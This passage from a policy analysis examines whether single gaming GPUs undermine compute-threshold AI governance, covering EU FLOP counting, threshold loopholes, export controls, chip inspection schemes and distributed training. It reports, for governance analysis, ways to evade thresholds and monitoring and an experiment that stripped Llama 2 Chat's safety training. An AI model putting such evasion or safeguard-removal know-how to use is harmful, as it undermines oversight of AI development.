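| Projecting gradients and mapping updates back | +0.5% | +16% |
| SVDs | +0.05% | +1.5% |

Checkpointing repeats the forward pass, raising the count from six operations per weight per token to about eight. Projection at rank r takes two matrix multiplications per update, or about 4r operations for each projected weight. At rank 1,024, that is 4,096 operations, regardless of how many tokens the update covers. Without checkpointing, the forward and backward passes take 24,576 operations per weight for an update on 4,096 tokens, and 32 times as many on the cluster, so projection adds noticeable work only with a single card's small batches.

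The SVDs add little to the FLOP count, but they can take longer than the rest of the training because they run far below a GPU's peak speed. A run can therefore become much slower without moving much closer to a legal threshold. Memory savings can also make a run faster by allowing larger batches, as they did with APOLLO, but the main FLOP total stays the same.

The Commission's list of compute that providers need not count includes "recomputation of activations to save memory", which covers the repeated forward pass. That list formally concerns the cumulative total for the 10²⁵ threshold. For smaller models, the guidelines define training compute as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and they offer the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which also omits recomputation. The optimizer's work does contribute directly to updates, so projection and SVDs arguably belong in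 the total, although the formula omits them.

Providers may instead calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of GPUs by the running time, the peak speed and the average share of that speed the GPUs achieved. The Commission assumes a share of 50% in its examples. For one 4090 running in FP8 for a year, this gives 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 11% below the figure from LLMQ's token count.

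This method can include recomputed operations in the count. Model FLOP utilisation measures how busy a GPU is by counting only the operations that the forward and backward passes require, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts repeated ones. A provider who used hardware FLOP utilisation would report eight operations for every six that count under the guidelines. The excess is a quarter of the reported figure, which is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows.

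Practice is less settled outside the EU guidelines. Heim and Koessler found no standard method for counting training compute in 2024 and recommended following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They also thought the details mattered little, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a discrepancy of one-third equals two or three months of growth.

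Lower precision doesn't reduce the count either. The Commission wants all operations counted equally, so an FP8 multiplication counts the same as a 32-bit one. Switching from BF16 to FP8 raises a 4090's yearly total from 3.7 × 10²¹ to 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, so its owner reaches a threshold sooner. Q-GaLore's INT8 weights make no difference, since the GPU converts them to BF16 before multiplying.

### The dispute over thresholds

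Heim and Koessler support using compute thresholds as an "initial filter". They argue that crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and that the precautions a developer has to take should then depend on the test results. They accept that some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it dangerous, and they want other rules to cover the dangerous models below it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes much the same case and gives an example of an ability that appeared only with scale. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did arithmetic no better than chance until their training passed about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A 4090 would need more than three years to perform that much computation. Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring. According to the article, however, all-or-nothing results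 are often what matters, as when a calculation has to be exactly right.

Cohere disputes the link between compute and capability. Its paper notes that cleaner data, fine-tuning, new architectures, and access to tools or documents while answering also improve models. It adds that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The parameter counts overstate the difference in compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. Training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times the compute used for Llama. The weaker model still used more compute, contrary to the assumption behind a compute threshold.

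Cohere also objected in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. That objection is now outdated. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI in which about 20 models appeared to have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2024. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10²³ and another 126 that might qualify, The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Critics now more often complain that the thresholds cover too many models.

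Pistillo and Villalobos support thresholds but look for ways around them. They estimate how much training compute a developer could save with several techniques and still end up with an equally capable model. Applied to one year on a 4090, their figures give:

| Technique | Estimated saving | What one 4090-year would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² |
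| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times | Up to 6 × 10²² |
| Extra computation for each answer | About 100 times | 6 × 10²³ |

Model expansion starts from a smaller trained model, enlarges it and continues training. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings, so the last column is only a rough guide.

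Distillation is probably the most useful of these for someone with a single card, and the EU's counting rules exclude the compute that went into the stronger model. If the developer uses that model to generate private training text, the compute for generating it does count towards the cumulative total, even for text the developer discards. The compute used to generate text in a public dataset doesn't count, so someone could train on a large public collection of model-written text without adding the compute that produced it to their total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for a compute saving of up to ten times when a developer reuses a model.

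The largest saving in training compute comes from letting a model compute longer before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute, and that for maths and programming, up to a million times as much can replace 99.9% or more. Existing thresholds don't count this extra computation. A company with a large data centre can use this loophole much more than the owner of one card, who has to produce every answer on the same slow GPU.

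These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it to filter models. Even with the hundredfold saving, a year of training on one 4090 would be equivalent to only about a seventeenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The models most likely to be missed are those just below the threshold, and their developers have thousands of GPUs.

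### Algorithmic progress is a different kind of saving

A method that saves memory lets a cheaper GPU do the same arithmetic, so it doesn't change whether a run crosses a compute threshold. Algorithmic progress does weaken thresholds, because it reduces the arithmetic needed to reach a given capability, eventually below a fixed number of FLOP.

GaLore belongs to the first kind, since it needs at least as much compute as well-tuned ordinary training to reach the same perplexity. Some related work has produced savings of the second kind, such as MoARa, which reached GaLore's final perplexity with 37% fewer FLOP. Glentis and colleagues' results with Stable-SPAM suggest that good settings for an ordinary optimizer may save even more compute.

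*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published in 2025, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. The studies behind this figure predate the current generation of models, so today's rate could be quite different.

If it did hold, a year on one 4090 would be equivalent to 10²³ of today's FLOP after about three years of progress, and 10²⁵ after about eight. This crude extrapolation assumes that improvements found on large clusters work equally well on one card, and that a model small enough to fit on that card can hold what a much larger one has learned. Projection has not reduced the FLOP a single card would need to match a 10²⁵ model, but a decade of algorithmic progress might reduce it to what the card can do in a year.

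Heim and Koessler see reasons both to lower and to raise compute thresholds. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold, which argues for lowering it. But better algorithms and cheaper hardware also bring more small developers above the threshold, so it should rise if models at that level turn out to be fairly harmless. In the EU, the pressure so far has been to raise thresholds.

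A threshold low enough to catch single-card training would also catch every run the size of GaLore 2 or Puro-2B, which produce the kind of research model that the Commission raised its threshold to exclude. A year of training on a 4090 stays under even 10²² FLOP, the figure in the Commission's draft, so the threshold would have to drop below 6 × 10²¹.

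## Chip controls, monitoring and access

A compute threshold works only if a regulator can learn that a run has crossed it, and for large runs the hardware gives a lot away. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms:

- Large runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them.
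- Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else off it.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Very few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Data-centre AI chips are also rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore track them without monitoring nearly all other computers.

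Nvidia designs gaming cards and TSMC makes their chips, so the supply is as concentrated as that of datacenter chips, and their speed is as easy to measure. But shops sell gaming cards to the public, and buyers keep them at home or resell them. If such cards could train the models governments worry about, it would be much harder to detect training runs or deny anyone the hardware.

### Export controls on gaming cards

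US export controls already cover the fastest gaming cards because the rule depends on speed. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* describes the measure, total processing performance (TPP), as twice the chip's highest throughput in any number format, multiplied by the number of bits in that format. A gaming card is exempt only if its TPP is below 4,800.

The doubling counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so for them the formula is

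TPP = trillion operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989.4 trillion operations per second in BF16, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The RTX 4090 reaches about 660 trillion in its fastest 8-bit mode, which is less precise than the one training software normally uses. That gives it a score of 5,300, about 10% over the limit.

For a few weeks in 2023 it was unclear whether the rule applied to the 4090. Nvidia named the card in an October filing, quoted in TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China*. A later filing left it out and mentioned a condition that the products be designed and marketed for data centres. TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban* took this as a sign that the card was exempt. But the restriction took effect on 17 November, as Walton reported in *Maximum PC*. Nvidia then sold a slower version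 in China, the RTX 4090D, which scores below 4,800.

According to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*, US controls also bar the standard RTX 5090 from mainland China, and Nvidia makes the 5090 D and 5090 D V2 for that market. The D V2 has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. In a Russian-language review, *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) found that it was only about 5% slower at high resolutions and that the cuts mattered mainly for AI work.

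For a 7B model, either gradient projection (GaLore) or offloading makes up for the missing 8 GB. However, GaLore doesn't affect which cards exceed the export-control limit of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), because the TPP formula doesn't include memory.

By late 2026, Chinese buyers were finding it harder to get any Nvidia hardware. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that both legal options, renting abroad and buying compliant cards, were becoming scarce. Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota, and a rack of B300s, a recent data-centre GPU, cost $2.8 million on the black market. China's own position on the compliant cards has also caused confusion. In June the card maker Colorful denied that China had ever banned the RTX 5090 D v2, as reported in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090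 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026).

Restricted cards still reach China. Reporters for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) travelled through Asia and met middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, and people at repair shops that salvage parts from the dead boards of banned GPUs.

Efforts to stop this trade now include checks at American shops. In autumn 2026 the retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo ID and a signed promise not to export the card. The form also asks where the buyer will install it (Morales, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, 2026). The paperwork follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement (TweakTown, *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID*, 2026). TechSpot doubts the promise is enforceable, since a buyer could sell the card years later to someone who then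 ships it abroad.

A file of buyers' names, ID documents and installation addresses is close to a registry of gaming cards, though it covers only one card model at one retailer. It is meant to stop exports, and the form does not restrict what buyers train at home.

### Monitoring proposals and their exemptions

Researchers who have designed monitoring systems for AI training mostly leave gaming cards out on purpose. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes one such system in detail:

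1. Software built into each data-centre chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check the saved weights against the records, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.
4. An international directory lists the owner of every chip, so that nobody can hide a stockpile.

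Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. Suppose a forbidden run used a share q of a developer's chips, and each of those chips holds a saved copy. To find the run with probability p, inspectors have to check

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. For a run on 1% of the chips, 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding it. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the inspectors come back for more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

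Gaming cards would not be in the directory, so inspectors would never pick one. Shavit argues that enforcing such rules on all hardware would mean policing what people do on their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He accepts that inspectors can't reliably detect runs below a certain size because some chips are untracked.

Sastry and colleagues recommend a similar exemption. They discuss an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud providers and physical limits on the connections between chips, but they use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips. One reason they give is that renting enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far beyond the means of any individual, university lab or start-up.

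The exemption becomes harder to defend as the limit on unmonitored hardware falls. On paper, six RTX 4090s match the BF16 throughput of one H100. If an international agreement allowed unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, 96 4090s would reach the limit. Luo and colleagues used 96 of the faster RTX 5090s to finish Puro-2B. An agreement that strict would have to count gaming cards or leave an obvious way around it. If the limit were several thousand H100s, almost all gaming cards could be left out of the count. A single card would be far below either limit.

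Shavit also considers what regulators could do if consumer chips became good enough for large training runs. They could search for undeclared data centres, regulate the fast network switches that large clusters need, or retrofit consumer chips with monitoring hardware. Only retrofitting would affect people with a single card at home.

### Who gains from saving memory

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Hardware turns money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

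performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

Here fₕ is the price performance of hardware and fₐ is the efficiency of algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet dataset cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This also benefits the developers with the largest budgets, so they keep their lead and remain the first to find new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

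Gradient projection affects fₕ by making cheaper hardware usable. It doesn't improve fₐ, since GaLore needs at least as many operations as well-tuned ordinary training. Offloading also makes cheaper hardware usable, so projection by itself does little to widen access, except on PCs with too little main memory for offloading.

APOLLO is an example of the performance effect. By freeing memory for larger batches, it let a lab with eight A100s train a 7B model three times as fast as with AdamW. The owner of a single 4090 gains far less by switching from offloading to projection.

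The largest developers probably gain much less than that lab. They can divide the optimizer state among their GPUs, so AdamW's 27 GB for a 7B model takes only 27 MB per GPU on a cluster of 1,000. Saving memory helps most when a group has only a few GPUs. The largest developers stay ahead because they can buy more computing power, an advantage that projection doesn't change.

Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, above which a better model is no more useful. Smaller developers can catch up on these tasks. If a 7B model is good enough for some harmful task, better models elsewhere won't stop anyone from using it. Better models can still help with defence, for example by finding software vulnerabilities first, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack can be easier than defence.

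### Many cards over slow connections

A group could also link many gaming cards. At LLMQ's FP8 speed, one 4090 performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so about 7,000 cards would be needed to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ in that time. In BF16, the same run would take about 11,000 cards. The 7,000 cards would cost $14 million at $2,000 each and draw about 3 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues put the data centres used for the largest models at over 100 megawatts, so power use alone might not reveal such a cluster.

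These figures assume that the cards lose no time to communication, which is unrealistic for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough compute to train a model with about 290 billion parameters, whose weights alone would fill 23 cards. The group would have to split the model across cards or keep most of it in main memory, and splitting requires fast connections that gaming cards lack.

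A 7B model avoids this problem because each card can hold a full copy and exchange only gradients, as in the data parallelism Zhao and colleagues suggested for GaLore. About 70 cards could reach 10²³ FLOP in 90 days this way. But the model's small size limits how much compute the group can put to good use. Even training on 36 trillion tokens, the amount in the Commission's Model C example, would take only 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15% of the systemic-risk threshold.

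Over the internet, even a 7B model is difficult. In a common way of averaging gradients, each card sends and receives about twice their total size for every update. With gradients in BF16 and a rank of 1,024, one exchange would take:

| What the cards exchange | Size (GB) | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 13.5 | 36 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 seconds |
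| GaLore's compressed gradients | 3.7 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds |
| Gradients compressed on both sides | 0.5 | 1.3 minutes | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

The first two speeds are typical of home connections, and the last is typical of a data centre. In GaLore's cluster run, each GPU processed 2,048 tokens per update, and a 4090 would process that many in less than a second. With a 1 Gbit/s connection and GaLore's compression, the card would be idle about 99% of the time.

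The last row of the table uses a method from Dang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From O(mn) to O(r^2)*. Where GaLore compresses one side of each gradient matrix, Dang and colleagues compress both, so the cards exchange only an r × r matrix. They measured the effect while training a 1B model:

| | Data per update (GB) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 5.09 | 2.74 |
| GaLore | 1.48 | 2.75 |
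| Compression on both sides | 0.21 | 3.08 |

GaLore cut communication by 71% with almost no increase in loss. Compressing both sides cut it by 96% but raised the loss substantially. Dang and colleagues call the performance comparable, yet their 1B model ended with a higher loss than the 2.93 their 350M model reached with AdamW.

Another approach is to communicate less often. Each site makes many updates to its own copy of the model, and then the sites average their copies. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with GPUs on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about ten years on a 4090. The run shows that training can be spread over long distances, but it used H100s in data centres, so it doesn't show that gaming cards can be used this way.

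Spreading a run over several sites can hide it even if every site uses data-centre chips. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses proposals that would make data centres verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute for a large model. If the threshold were published, evaders could avoid the check by dividing the run among enough data centres to stay below it at each one. The article describes a network of millions of home computers as possible but unlikely. The EU threshold applies to a model's total compute, so splitting a run would not change its legal status, but it would make the total harder for regulators to discover.

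### Downloading a model instead

Most people who want a capable model at home have no reason to pretrain one. An RTX 4090 would need more than a century to repeat Meta's training of Llama 3 8B, but downloading the finished weights at 100 Mbit/s takes about 20 minutes.

Small open models have also improved quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Hyperdimensional reports that 18 months later, some models with eight billion parameters matched the original version on key benchmarks. This comparison probably overstates the small models' abilities, since benchmarks test only some of what a large model can do, and the gap may have changed since 2024. Even so, 18 months is much shorter than the decades a gaming card would need to train such a model.

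Fine-tuning then lets the owner change how the model behaves. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The altered model complied with most harmful requests, although Meta had invested heavily in safety testing. Meta's original training run, which used most of the compute, took place in data centres that a monitoring scheme could cover.

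Chip controls can do little about model weights once a developer releases them. Shavit notes that people can copy weights undetectably and run the models on consumer GPUs, since running a model requires far less communication between GPUs than training it. Pilz and colleagues describe releasing weights as irreversible. A developer who offers a model only through an online service can still block users or add safeguards later. Decisions about releasing weights therefore affect access to capable models at home far more than the ability to pretrain a 7B model on one card does.

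### Does ordinary hardware undermine compute governance?

Since before GaLore, some people have argued that compute governance is bound to fail because researchers will keep finding ways to use ordinary hardware. In 2019, a method called SLIDE trained one kind of neural network on a 44-core CPU 3.5 times as fast as on a V100, a data-centre GPU, by computing only the few units likely to respond to each input. SLIDE depended on networks in which most units stay inactive, and AI developers kept buying GPUs. If it had worked for large language models, controls on AI chips would have been much less effective.

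Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental reason why people couldn't link many gaming GPUs to train a model, and they warn that a motivated group might accept slower training. Export controls add to the incentive, because developers who can't buy the best chips look for ways to use more of the weaker ones. TweakTown reported in September 2026 that RTX 5090 gaming cards were already ending up in AI servers in bulk.

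Their main reply is that governments care most about the strongest models. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, but the compute used at the frontier keeps rising, so the first models with a new dangerous ability should still come from large data centres. Controls on those data centres would give society some time to prepare before the ability reaches ordinary hardware. Sastry and colleagues urge governments to use that time to develop defences.

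This reply doesn't work for specialised models that are dangerous without being large. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at only 10²⁰ FLOP, and they expect similar biological tools to be useful for designing weapons. If a 4090 ran as efficiently on such a model as it does on language models, it could do that much computation in about six days. Sastry and colleagues concede that hardware controls can't reliably reach models this small and that governments will need other policies for them.
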